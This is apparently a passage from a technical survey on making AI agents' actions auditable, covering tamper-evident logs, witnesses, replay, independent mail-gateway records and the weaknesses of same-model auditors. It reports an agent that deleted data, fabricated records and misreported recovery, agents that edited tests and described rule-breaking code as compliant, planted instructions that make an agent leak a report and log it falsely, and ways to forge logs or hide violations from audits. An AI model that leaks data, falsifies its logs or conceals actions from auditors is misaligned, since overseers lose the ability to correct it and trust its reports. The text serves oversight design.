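Search labels let an auditor check that the log's keeper has returned every entry with a given label. Suppose the program that submits entries labels every external email. Each hash in the tree can then also record whether any entry beneath it has that label. When an auditor asks for all external emails, the keeper returns them with a proof that every branch it left out contains no labeled entries. The auditor still has to trust the program to label emails correctly, and the proof covers only emails in the log.

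The same labels let a keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. In one test, Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from a single server, which were 1.92% of the total, and the remaining tree took up 2.29% of its original size. But the keeper can no longer produce proofs for checkpoints in the deleted stretches, so auditors have to check those checkpoints before the deletion.

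### Two readers, two histories

A keeper can pass all these checks and still deceive its readers. Suppose the operator of an email agent keeps two seven-entry versions of the agent's log. Entry 2 shows the same report going to a press address in one version and to the firm's lawyers in the other. The operator shows the press version to a customer who already knows about the leak, and the lawyers version to a regulator who doesn't.

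This is a split view. The customer and the regulator each get a signed checkpoint, valid inclusion proofs, and valid consistency proofs as the log grows. Both can check for years without finding an error, because each proof only shows that what the operator told one reader is consistent with other things it told the same reader.

The two readers can detect the fraud by comparing checkpoints. If both have a checkpoint for size 7, they'll see two different roots, both signed by the operator. Nobody else could have made those signatures, so the readers can show the pair to a court as evidence.

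If the customer's checkpoint is for size 5 and the regulator's is for size 7, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two. The operator can't supply one, but it can say that its server is down, and a missing answer is weaker evidence than two contradictory signatures. If the regulator has a full copy of her version of the log, she can instead compute its root at size 5 and find that it differs from the root in the customer's signed checkpoint.

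The operator cannot repair a split view, because no later checkpoint can extend both versions. To hide it, the operator has to prevent the customer and the regulator from comparing checkpoints for as long as either still has an old one.

How much protection this gives depends on whether readers compare roots. Laurie and colleagues wrote in their 2013 specification that Merkle trees "avoid the need to blindly trust logs", since readers can efficiently detect a split view by comparing roots. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, is more cautious in its revision of that specification. It tells readers to treat each log as a trusted third party, because a log can show different views to different readers, and it leaves gossip, the exchange of checkpoints between readers, to future research. Both positions are reasonable, because the tree makes comparison efficient but neither specification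 requires readers to do it.

In Crosby and Wallach's design, a client that adds an event must immediately pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. The auditors also exchange checkpoints with one another. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that two machines exchange chained values. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extends this to several services that distrust one another and link their histories together.

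### Witnesses

Gossip depends on many readers communicating with each other, whereas witnesses compare checkpoints before any reader receives them. Haber and Stornetta described an early form of witnessing in 1991 as their second scheme. The hash of a document determines, through a pseudorandom generator, which other clients must sign and date it, so a cheat can't choose the signers. If one client in ten is corrupt and the scheme requires 20 signatures, a cheat would have to try about 10²⁰ documents before finding one whose signers were all corrupt.

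Haber and Stornetta say the scheme could cope even if 90% of clients were corrupt, but the same protection would then take nearly 440 signatures on every document. That seems a lot to ask of clients who have to answer at once. Haber and Stornetta also suggest accepting a certain number of replies out of a larger group, in case some clients can't be reached.

Those clients sign only the time at which they saw a hash. A witness to a log, by contrast, stores the size and root of the last checkpoint it signed. When the operator submits a new checkpoint, it must also supply a consistency proof from the stored one, and the witness signs only if the proof is valid. The witness doesn't need to see any entries, so an operator can use witnesses for a confidential log.

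Suppose readers accept a checkpoint only if at least three of five named witnesses have signed it. For a split view, the operator needs three signatures on the press version and three on the lawyers' version. With only five witnesses, at least one has to sign both. An honest witness won't do that, because neither version extends the other, so the split view fails if all five are honest.

But a single corrupt witness is enough for this attack to succeed. If E will sign anything, the operator can show the press version to A and B, show the lawyers' version to C and D, and have E sign both. The four honest witnesses each see only one version and find nothing wrong with it, so both versions get the required three signatures out of five.

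Rewriting a log that all five witnesses have already signed is harder, because the honest ones have stored the old root and will refuse to sign a new one. The operator therefore needs three corrupt witnesses. If only three witnesses signed the original, the operator needs one corrupt witness, because the other two have no record of the original and will sign the new version.

If readers require t signatures out of n witnesses, a split view needs at least 2t − n corrupt witnesses. Raising the threshold makes collusion harder, but also makes the log more likely to stall when witnesses are offline.

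| Signatures required | Corrupt witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

With a threshold of two, the operator can present a split view without any witness being dishonest, since A and B can sign one version while C and D sign the other. Thresholds of half the witnesses or fewer therefore don't prevent split views. One remedy is for witnesses to publish every checkpoint they sign. Any reader could then see that A's and C's lists have different roots for the same log size.

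These counts assume that the witnesses are independent. If the operator's own firm runs all five, a regulator who suspects the firm gains nothing from their signatures. An honest witness can also fail if someone restores it from an old backup, because it loses its record of the latest checkpoint and may sign a second version.

Bayer and colleagues already imagined combining these methods. A company would keep its accounts in a hash chain and send the head to a shared service. The service would gather many heads into a tree at regular intervals and have randomly chosen participants sign the root. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, builds logging into the issuing of website certificates. Each certificate authority would keep a log of everything it issues, and other parties would check the log's operation and add their signatures to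 the authority's.

### False entries and unread logs

Five honest witnesses will sign a log that was false from the start, because they check only that new entries were added without changing the old ones. Crosby and Wallach likewise accept that a malicious client can insert garbage. They promise only that nobody can later hide or change a correctly inserted event without detection.

That promise depends on someone checking. Crosby and Wallach note that if the keeper knows nobody will ever audit a particular checkpoint, it can tamper freely with the events that checkpoint covers. They allow auditors to save work by checking a random selection, because a keeper who tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught. If auditors check one checkpoint in a hundred, a keeper who issues 500 false ones has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, but one who issues a single false checkpoint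 to a single reader has a 99% chance, and the outcome of many audits depends on a single event.

Someone also has to read the entries. The IETF states that certificate logs do not detect wrongly issued certificates and rely on interested parties, such as domain owners, to watch for them. A party that reads a log for entries that shouldn't be there is called a monitor. Some checks require a copy of the entire log, and Google expects only a few dedicated auditors to do them.

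Monitors can also find a fraudulent certificate too late. When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it immediately returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period. The log may also serve a checkpoint that is out of date by up to the same period. A fraudulent certificate can therefore be in use for up to twice that period before anyone can find it in the log.

Monitoring works for certificates because a website's owner can recognise a certificate she didn't request. An agent's log of emails may have no such reader. The recipient of each email knows what arrived but usually can't see the log. An outside auditor who reads "report sent to lawyers" has no reason to doubt it unless she can also get the mail gateway's record.

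## What no log can prove about events it never recorded

An auditor who has only the agent's own log can't tell whether it is complete, however well hashes and witnesses protect it. Zhao proves this in a small model of an audit. As before, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. The mail gateway and the authorization server, which Zhao calls independent writers, are accurate and beyond the audited party's control. The audited party may leave an action out of its own log, but it never records one it didn't take.

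The claim under audit is that every action of some kind met a stated policy. In the email case, the policy requires a grant, Zhao's term for the approved permission, for each external email with an attachment. The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period.
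- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each action met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

Zhao calls a rule for choosing between these verdicts sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. A rule that always returns "undecidable" is sound but useless, so the important question is when a sound rule can return another verdict.

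### Two histories behind one log

Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, a and b, each with a valid grant. If the agent sent only those two, the claim that every email it sent had a grant is true. If it also sent c, which had no grant, and left c out of the log, the claim is false, but the log is identical.

A rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Zhao's same-records lemma generalises this to any two possible histories that produce the same records. If a claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The proof makes no assumption about cryptography, so a better hash function or signature would not change the result.

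Zhao draws three corollaries. The first, on coverage, is that no sound rule can ever return "supported" if the audited party could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record the auditor reads. Reading the authorization server's log as well as the agent's doesn't help here, because c never involved the server, so the server's log contains the grants for a and b in both histories.

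The second corollary covers approvals. If only the agent's side recorded that a person approved an email, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved it. (Zhao assumes that the audited party doesn't invent actions, but this assumption doesn't cover approvals.) The same problem arises if an independent record of the approval leaves out something the policy requires, such as the recipient.

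According to the third corollary, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's entries can't justify "supported" either. The agent signs the same entries, a and b, in both histories, so the chain has the same head and every witness signs the same root. Leaving c out required no deletion because it was never an entry.

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the gateway's log contains c and identifies the agent as its sender, and the server's complete log has no grant for it. Every history that fits these records includes an unapproved email, so the claim is false however many other emails the agent sent. In Zhao's case, the grant log is incomplete for another email, tx-31, because the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. No surviving record contains a grant for tx-31, but one may have existed, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable".

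These results are about certainty, and auditors often accept less. Zhao leaves aside sampling and materiality (which errors are large enough to matter). Financial auditors use both to reach conclusions at an accepted level of risk. An auditor who had read the harness's code and found that it logs every email might reasonably believe that the log is complete. Her belief would depend on the code review and on the reviewed code having been in use, because the log would look the same whether or not it was complete.

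### Three emails in one log, four in the other

When an auditor finds three emails in the agent's signed log and four at the gateway, as in Zhao's case, she matches the two logs in both directions. She looks for a log entry for every delivery, to test whether the agent's log is complete, and for a delivery for every log entry, to test whether the recorded emails went out. The email tx-19 passes easily. Its entry in the agent's log refers to a grant, and the server's log shows that a signed-in user approved that grant for the same recipient and file. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds after the approval, along with a hash of the attachment that it computed itself and that matches the agent's.

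The fourth delivery has no log entry and no grant, so the claim is false if the agent sent it. However, the gateway identifies only the account, which people can also use, and the claim does not cover emails sent by people. All three logs are consistent with either the agent or a person having sent the email, so the same-records lemma applies again and the fourth email stays undecidable. Zhao suggests that the gateway also record which client program sent each message.

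An outside checkpoint of the agent's log, which Zhao's firm doesn't have, could show whether somebody had removed an entry after the log was committed, but it couldn't distinguish an email from the agent that the harness never logged from one that a person sent.

The claim about March fails anyway, because the unapproved email to the press address contradicts it. Even without that email, an auditor could not support the claim because of the fourth delivery.

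### Messages that commit their sender

A gateway is a second writer that somebody has to install and run. An older approach gets its independent evidence from whoever receives a message. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed such a system for networks of computers whose owners don't trust one another. Each computer, or node, keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. If Alice's node sends a message to Bob's, the following happens:

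1. Alice's node logs the message. It then attaches an authenticator, a signed statement of the entry's number and the hash of the chain at that point.
2. Bob's node discards the message if the signature is invalid. Otherwise it logs the message together with Alice's authenticator, and returns an authenticator of its own. Each node now has signed evidence that the other logged the exchange.
3. Bob's node forwards Alice's authenticator to her witnesses, a group of other nodes. They ask for her log and check that all the authenticators they hold lie on one chain. If Alice keeps one log for Bob and another for Carol, she fails this check.
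4. A witness takes a trusted copy of the software that Alice should be running, feeds it the inputs from her log and compares its outputs with the logged ones. PeerReview requires the software to be deterministic, which means that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Any difference therefore proves a fault.
5. If Alice's node doesn't answer a request, the witnesses mark it as suspected, and other nodes can refuse to deal with it until it responds.

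Unlike the witnesses that sign checkpoints, these witnesses read the whole log and rerun the software. Step 2 also prevents a node from inventing incoming messages, because the node would need the supposed sender's signature.

PeerReview would settle the question of the fourth email if the gateway rejected any message from the agent's account that lacked an authenticator. An email from the agent would carry an authenticator, which is the agent's signed commitment to a log entry. If the agent didn't produce that entry when asked, it would be caught. A person using the same account couldn't make the authenticator without the agent's key.

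Haeberlen and colleagues offer two guarantees. First, if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually has proof against the culprit or an accomplice, or permanently suspects one of them. This guarantee requires every node to be correct or have at least one correct witness. Second, no correct node ever exposes or permanently suspects another correct node.

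Meeting that requirement with certainty takes many witnesses. If up to a tenth of 1,000 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 100. If the operators accept a small probability P that some node has only faulty witnesses, the number falls to

ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

rounded up, where N is the number of nodes and φ the largest fraction that may be faulty. With P at one in a million, nine witnesses per node are enough. Even a few are costly. In a test on a day's traffic from a real email network, five witnesses per node raised the average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second.

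In another test, three nodes falsely replied that a stored object didn't exist, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. The node that had stored the object was offline by then, but it had left signed evidence with others.

PeerReview can't detect faults that don't affect any message to a correct node. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The log is intact and the replay succeeds, because the software behaves correctly on a false reading. Detecting the fault would require a reading from another station nearby or a satellite image.

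It also misses faults that only faulty nodes observed. Suppose a client may not request more storage from a server until it has released what it already has. If a client breaks this rule and the server detects the violation but does not report it, a third node that receives only correct messages from the server has no evidence against either of them. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults of little practical relevance, because the faulty nodes still appear to behave correctly to every correct node.

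That answer is fair for shared storage, but less so for a leak. If an agent sends a client's file through a cooperating mail server to someone who wants it, every node involved may have reason not to report the transfer. The client is harmed but isn't a node in the network, so it never receives a message that could serve as evidence.

### Replaying a whole machine

Programmers have to build PeerReview into each application. In 2010, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, avoided this by recording beneath the software. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, under the control of a program called a monitor. If Alice relies on software that runs on Bob's computer, she can check it as follows:

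1. Alice and Bob agree on an image, a complete copy of the operating system and programs. Bob runs it in a virtual machine.
2. Bob's monitor keeps a PeerReview-style log of network messages. It also records every event that a replay couldn't otherwise reproduce, such as clock readings and the exact point in the program at which a hardware signal arrived.
3. Alice saves the authenticators that come with messages from Bob's machine.
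4. She later asks for the log, checks it against her authenticators and replays it on her own copy of the image. If the outputs differ from the logged ones, she can give the log to a third party, who can repeat the check.

Alice doesn't have to trust the monitor. If Bob alters the log, it won't match her authenticators. If he changes the software so that it sends messages the agreed image could never send, her replay will fail no matter what the monitor recorded. A full audit is therefore guaranteed to detect any network behaviour the agreed software couldn't have produced, and it never reports a fault in a correct machine.

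Haeberlen and colleagues tried this on Counterstrike, an online shooting game. They examined 26 cheating programs from internet forums and found that a player had to install each one inside the virtual machine, where replay would reveal it. They ran four, and the audits caught the cheater each time. The replay took about as long as the game.

Only four of the 26 cheats would be detectable in any implementation. One of these is unlimited ammunition, because no correct run of the game lets a player fire more shots than he has. But a cheat that aims the player's weapon could run on a separate device that sends false mouse movements to the virtual machine. The monitor would log them as local inputs, and the replay would accept them. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest using input devices that sign what they send.

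The audit also misses faults in the agreed software, because Alice's copy has them too. For example, a monitor beneath SWE-agent would record the incoming reply that SWE-agent leaves out of its own saved record, so the evidence would survive. The audit would still report no fault, because Alice's copy of SWE-agent would also leave the reply out.

### When the model's output can't be repeated

With deterministic software, replay can reveal an action that the log leaves out. If the logged inputs make the program send email c, Alice's copy sends c during the replay, and she sees that c is missing from the log. To hide c, Bob has to remove or change whatever input caused it.

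In an AI agent, that input is a reply from a language model, and an auditor often can't reproduce the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same model and got 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The outputs differed because computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on things like how many other requests the server is processing. A tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it.

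The SGLang system for running models can keep this order fixed, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A verifier using the same hardware and software could then require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect tests will still have to allow for small differences, because providers use different chips and programs.

Another approach is to record the model's replies and reuse them. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes agent software that stores every reply under a hash of the request that produced it. In a replay, the software returns the stored reply, and in strict mode it stops at the first event that differs from the log. This tests whether the software acted correctly on the replies in the log, but not whether the model gave those replies.

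Suppose the model's reply told the harness to send c. In the log, the operator replaces that reply with "task finished" and deletes the record that c was sent. The harness still replays perfectly, because stopping is the correct response to "task finished". The forged reply has the same effect as the false mouse movements in Counterstrike. The operator couldn't forge it if the model provider signed every reply, and an auditor could also compare the log with the provider's own copy, as long as the provider is independent of the operator.

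If the auditor has the model herself, she can test a reply without reproducing it exactly. Karvonen and colleagues' method needs the random seed that the provider used to choose tokens. The verifier feeds the prompt and the claimed reply into her copy of the model, and works out which token she would have chosen at each position. She then computes

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is random noise that the seed determines, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. The subscripts v and p mark the verifier's and the provider's choices. If both chose the same token, δ is zero; a large δ means the claimed token was an unlikely choice. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. From 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a cheaper, compressed version of it.

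This works well against a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model for everything. A single forged "task finished" is harder to detect because it contains only a few tokens. One token's score rarely gives enough information, so Karvonen and colleagues combine the scores of many. They also warn about methods that instead check a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A provider can write any text, run it through the model and submit a valid fingerprint, even though the model never generated the text.

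### Testing the model's assumptions

Zhao assumes that the audited party never invents an action. A software bug can break this assumption, and so can an intruder who wants to incriminate somebody. Dropping the assumption doesn't weaken the lemma, because doing so only adds possible histories, and the two that differ over email c remain.

If the agent's log could contain inventions, contradictions that rely on the agent's own entries are weaker. For the email to the press address, the gateway's log shows the delivery, but only the agent's entry shows that the agent sent it. If that entry could be invented, the auditor would need the gateway to identify the sender. Reconciling the two logs also helps, since an invented email has no matching delivery. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, a second log outside the harness exposed both omissions and inventions that a hash chain missed.

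The second assumption, that independent writers are beyond the audited party's control, fails when a regulator suspects the whole firm. The gateway then belongs to the audited party, so the first corollary applies to its log and to any other internal log the firm adds. Even an honest writer adds no independent evidence if it only copies what the agent sends it. Zhao's gateway avoids this by computing the attachment's hash from the file it delivers.

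The last assumption is that every relevant action must pass through an independent writer. Dai and colleagues point out that a harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so a second writer can be placed at either point. But a mail gateway records only email. If the agent can also use a web browser, it could upload the same attachment to a file-sharing site, and the gateway's log would omit the upload even if its record of email were accurate and complete. Blocking all other connections from the agent's machine would prevent this, unless another agent or a person uploaded the file on the agent's behalf.

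Zhao's rewritten claim would still be true after the upload, since it covers only emails. Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same problem in PeerReview as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the law, because an audit can detect only breaches of the rule as written. If the firm wants to assure clients that no file leaves without a person's approval, its claim has to cover uploads, and the firm needs an independent record of those too.

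## Why the audited process must not control its own record

Zhao's same-records lemma rules out certainty when an auditor has only the agent's own log, but such a log might still make it much more likely that the agent kept to the rules. The argument against relying on it therefore has to be about probability:

1. A record supports a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false.
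2. A process that decides what goes into a record can make it come out the same whether the claim is true or false.
3. If one model chooses both an action and the log entry about it, whatever corrupts the first choice can corrupt the second.
4. So a log that such a process controls gives little support to the claim that the process behaved well, unless the auditor has evidence from outside its control.

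The first premise is ordinary reasoning about evidence, and probability theory gives it an exact form:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | claim true) / P(record | claim false)

Suppose an auditor starts out 80% confident that a person approved every email, which is odds of 4 to 1. The agent's log shows an approval for each one, as it always would if the claim were true. If an agent that skipped an approval would produce such a log only 5% of the time, her odds increase by a factor of 20 and her confidence rises to about 99%. If it would produce such a log 95% of the time, the same log raises her confidence only to about 81%.

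The second premise is only that the process *can* produce the same record however it behaved. Many agents' logs are accurate, and an auditor may have good grounds for trusting one, but those grounds come from outside the log. Entries that count against the process are more credible than entries in its favor, because software or staff trying to make an agent look compliant would be unlikely to invent a violation.

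### Why no intent to deceive is needed

Suppose the agent sends a report to a press address and then logs "report sent to lawyers". The agent may be lying, or it may have misread the press address as the law firm's, so that one mistake produced both the wrong recipient and the wrong entry. Or a document in the inbox may have contained hidden instructions to forward the report and describe the email as routine. Training can also lead to false entries if it rewards a model for reporting that work is finished, whether or not it is. Intent matters for assigning blame, but the entry is equally useless to the auditor in all these cases.

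*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts a case that Fortune reported. An investor was building a product with a coding agent from Replit, and had written his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, created about four thousand fake user records, and wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the lost data. Huang describes the fake records as an attempt to cover the damage. A model that merely filled an empty database with plausible data and guessed incorrectly about recovery would have misled him just as badly.

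*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale in a controlled experiment. AI agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, and some cheated by handling only the tested cases or by editing the tests. The agents couldn't tamper with their logs, but 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, so a reviewer who relied on the reports would have missed those violations.

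### One email under two designs

A procedural safeguard protects a record only if some person or process follows a rule. Examples include an instruction to log every email, a logging tool that the model may call, and a rule that administrators don't edit logs. A structural safeguard works whatever the audited process does, because it depends on where the system captures records and who holds the keys and storage.

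Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in a document that the agent will read. They tell it to send the quarterly report to a press address and to log the email as sent to the firm's lawyers. Under a procedural design, the following happens:

1. The prompt tells the model to log every external email, and the harness offers it a mail tool and a logging tool.
2. The model reads the document and calls the mail tool with the press address. The harness sends the email.
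3. The model calls the logging tool with the text "report sent to lawyers". It could also have skipped this call.
4. The harness adds the text to a hash chain and signs it. The administrators never touch the file.

Only the model broke a rule, and the hash chain now protects a false entry. A structural design handles the same email differently:

1. The agent's machine can send data out only through the mail gateway. The network enforces this, and the agent has no credentials for changing the network's settings.
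2. The model calls the mail tool with the press address, and the harness passes the email to the gateway.
3. The gateway takes the recipient from the email itself, hashes the attachment, and writes both to storage that the agent's account can't modify. It holds the email until the storage confirms the entry.
4. The gateway delivers the email and logs the result. The storage sends a new checkpoint to witnesses outside the firm.
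5. The model writes "report sent to lawyers" in its own log, as before.

The report still reaches the press, because this design records emails without blocking them. But the gateway's log entry shows the press address, and an auditor who compares the two logs will find the mismatch.

Steps 1 and 3 correspond to principles in Tallam's architecture for governing agents. One is complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder described as checking every access to every object. Tallam extends it to every step of an agent's work, with seven points at which the system can intervene. The other is that an action doesn't go ahead until every part of the system responsible for enforcing a decision confirms it has done so. If the storage fails, the gateway stops sending emails, so the firm loses some working time rather than records.

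The boundary can also lie inside the agent software. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes a system whose agents can only propose changes. A "meta-agent" checks each proposal against a fixed list of conditions, accepts or refuses it, and writes exactly one log entry per decision. If two agents share a budget of $100,000 and propose to spend $45,000 and $60,000, the meta-agent can accept only one proposal and logs why it refused the other. Sterling proves that this log is faithful even if a language model makes wild or malicious proposals. The proof doesn't cover signals from outside, which the harness has to record faithfully, so a false delivery report from the harness could enter the log as a correctly recorded input.

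Whether a safeguard is structural depends on whom the auditor suspects. For a regulator who suspects the whole firm, the gateway is merely procedural, because it works only if the managers don't tamper with it. She would need a record the firm doesn't control, such as the one on the recipient's mail server.

### How far ordinary controls go

Firms kept useful audit records long before they had Merkle trees. They restrict who can edit a log, divide duties so that the person who makes payments doesn't also keep the books, copy entries promptly to a separate server, and discipline staff who break the rules. These controls are cheap and don't require outside parties, and most large firms already have the software and the people. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, proposes adapting employee controls to AI agents. Firms would back written instructions with permissions,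 approval gates, monitoring and logging, and would periodically test whether agents obey their restrictions under attack.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, one sentence stating the rule ended the cheating in every model, with or without pressure to pass the tests. A threat of review deterred only one of the models in the main experiment. Operators should include such a sentence, but the result doesn't show that it would still work against planted instructions that contradict it.

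Several of the traditional controls are already structural, at least against the agent:

| Control | Against the agent | Against an administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Structural, if the agent can't change its own permissions | Procedural, if the administrator grants the permissions |
| Separation of duties | Structural, if the log's keeper has credentials that the agent lacks | Structural, until the people involved cooperate |
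| Prompt copying to a log server | Structural for entries that have arrived, but no help if they were false | Structural, if other staff run the server |
| Discipline for breaches | Procedural | Procedural |

The procedural view is therefore strongest where it relies on separate accounts, separate people and separate machines. The disagreement is about instructions, self-reports and discipline, and discipline changes most when the subject is a model. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that liability can't deter an AI agent because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest restricting, retraining, suspending or decommissioning an agent that exceeds its authority. These measures stop an agent that has been caught, but they deter other agents only if training has made those agents respond to the threat of such measures. The operator has assets and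 a reputation to protect, so it has a reason to supervise the agent well, but also a reason to prefer a flattering log.

Separation of duties loses some of its value when copies of one model fill both roles, because a planted instruction that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other. Two human clerks seldom make the same mistake on the same invoice. An hourly copy to a log server may be enough for an office of people, but an agent can act and then edit its log within seconds, so its log has to be copied faster. Of these controls, access control transfers best from people to agents, provided that nobody gives the agent an administrator's credentials to save time.

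### Grading the evidence

A yes-or-no judgement that an audit is independent hides these differences. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, replace it with three grades from 0 to 3. They grade who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how well the evidence resists tampering. The evidence grade depends on the strongest adversary whose tampering a reader could still detect:

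| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that a reader could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle log, with roots that outside witnesses have checked | Also changes by the operator, host or provider after the log commits a record |
| 3 | Records from attested execution, in which protected hardware certifies which code ran | Also records that the provider fabricated before committing them |

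The evidence gets the grade of the weakest record on which the auditor's conclusion depends, and the whole audit gets the lowest of its three grades. An audit therefore scores 0 if a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor runs the audited company's own model on the agent's own reports. A log that only its operator has signed gets 1 for evidence, although it can get the top grade on Nian and colleagues' scale.

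Even grade 3 does not establish that a record is complete or true. Attestation shows which code ran. If that code lets the model write its own log text, the model can log "report sent to lawyers" when no report was sent, and the hardware will still certify the code that stored the entry. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that kept hashes for 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the content, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of the first eight megabytes can be correct, signed and witnessed without covering the rest. They therefore ask that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the record's maker left out and why.

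### An auditor built on the same model

A firm might ask a second AI agent to check the first one's log. If both use the same model, they share many of its flaws. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the effect of these shared flaws with a method from reliability engineering, a field in which two backup pumps are considered less useful than they seem if one power cut can stop both.

Let γ be the chance that a shared flaw makes both agents miss a fault, and let q be each agent's chance of missing it otherwise. Each agent's overall chance of missing a fault is

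p = γ + (1 − γ)q

and the chance that both miss it is γ + (1 − γ)q².

They set p at 10% and assume that 90% of misses come from shared flaws, which makes γ 9%. The first agent then misses 100 out of 1,000 faults, and the second agent misses 90 of those too because they come from shared flaws. The second agent catches nearly all of the other ten, or 9.9% of the 100. They also assume that an internal audit team reports 60% of what the second agent finds. The audit therefore reports 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed.

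That figure applies to two kinds of fault in an agent that checks invoices: planted instructions that suppress a warning, and a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The figure is zero for an operator who rewrites the log or two agents that secretly coordinate. The model assumes that nobody can detect either without evidence of at least grade 2, and this audit has only the provider's logs, which are grade 1. A better auditor does not change that result. In the same model, a regulator-appointed auditor on entirely separate technology finds 85.9% of the planted instructions and 100% of the duplicate invoices, but still finds no cases of the other two faults if it reads only provider logs.

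Nobody has measured the 90% or the 60%. When Ghanem and Al-Bander vary the first between 80% and 95% and the second between 40% and 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. They also leave out anything the human team finds through its own checks. As they acknowledge, the 5.9% should not be quoted as a detection rate for real audits.

Adding more auditors that run on the same model helps little. With k of them, the chance that a fault escapes everyone is γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ under the same simplification. This never falls below γ, which is 9% here. One fully independent reviewer would reduce the chance to 1%. The 9% floor is also an assumption. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept a criticism from Taiko Toeda, who replicated their study, that data on pairs of reviewers can't show whether a floor exists. Some faults may just be hard for everyone to find, and a large enough panel would eventually catch those.

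Buying the second model from another vendor is only a partial remedy. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. For the most important checks, they recommend fixed rules in ordinary software. For example, a short program can match the gateway's deliveries against the authorization server's permissions.

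### Audits that give an agent a reason to hide

In an October 2026 working paper, Joshua Gans and Richard Holden built an economic model of an agent that responds to audits and can choose to conceal its actions. According to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, a provider in the model sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. The agent can take an authorised or an unauthorised action, and can spend effort making the unauthorised one harder to detect.

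In this model, more frequent audits deter some violations, but agents that still break the rules conceal their violations more thoroughly. A provider therefore can't conclude that violations are disappearing just because its audits catch fewer violators.

A calculation much simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Let a be the chance of an audit, s the chance that the evidence survives concealment, and F the penalty. The expected penalty is a × s × F. If the chance of an audit is 1%, the penalty is 2,000 and the evidence always survives, the expected penalty is 20, so a violation that gains the agent 10 isn't worthwhile. If the agent can cut s to 10% at a cost of 1, its total expected cost falls to 3, and the violation becomes worthwhile. A penalty ten times as large would deter it again, but if the agent can reduce s to zero at low cost, no penalty is large enough. Reducing s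 by any amount lowers the expected penalty by a × F times that amount, so more frequent audits and heavier penalties both increase the incentive to conceal.

Gans and Holden find that occasional random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if the evidence survives the agent's attempts to conceal it, the agent doesn't learn before acting whether it has been picked for an audit, and the provider can build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective. The first condition is why the evidence should be stored where the agent can't reach it.

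An agent may be given a task that it can't complete within the rules. If it gets credit only for completing the task, and the worst penalty is losing that credit, an unauthorised attempt can be more attractive than stopping. Giving credit for stopping or for disclosing the problem makes the unauthorised attempt less attractive by comparison.

These results are theoretical, and as Market Business News notes, the paper doesn't test the controls in a working company. The penalty condition may also be hard to meet because it depends on the assumption that training can give a model the objective its provider wants. A model that misreads an address isn't weighing penalties. Independent records don't need that assumption because they also preserve evidence of honest mistakes.

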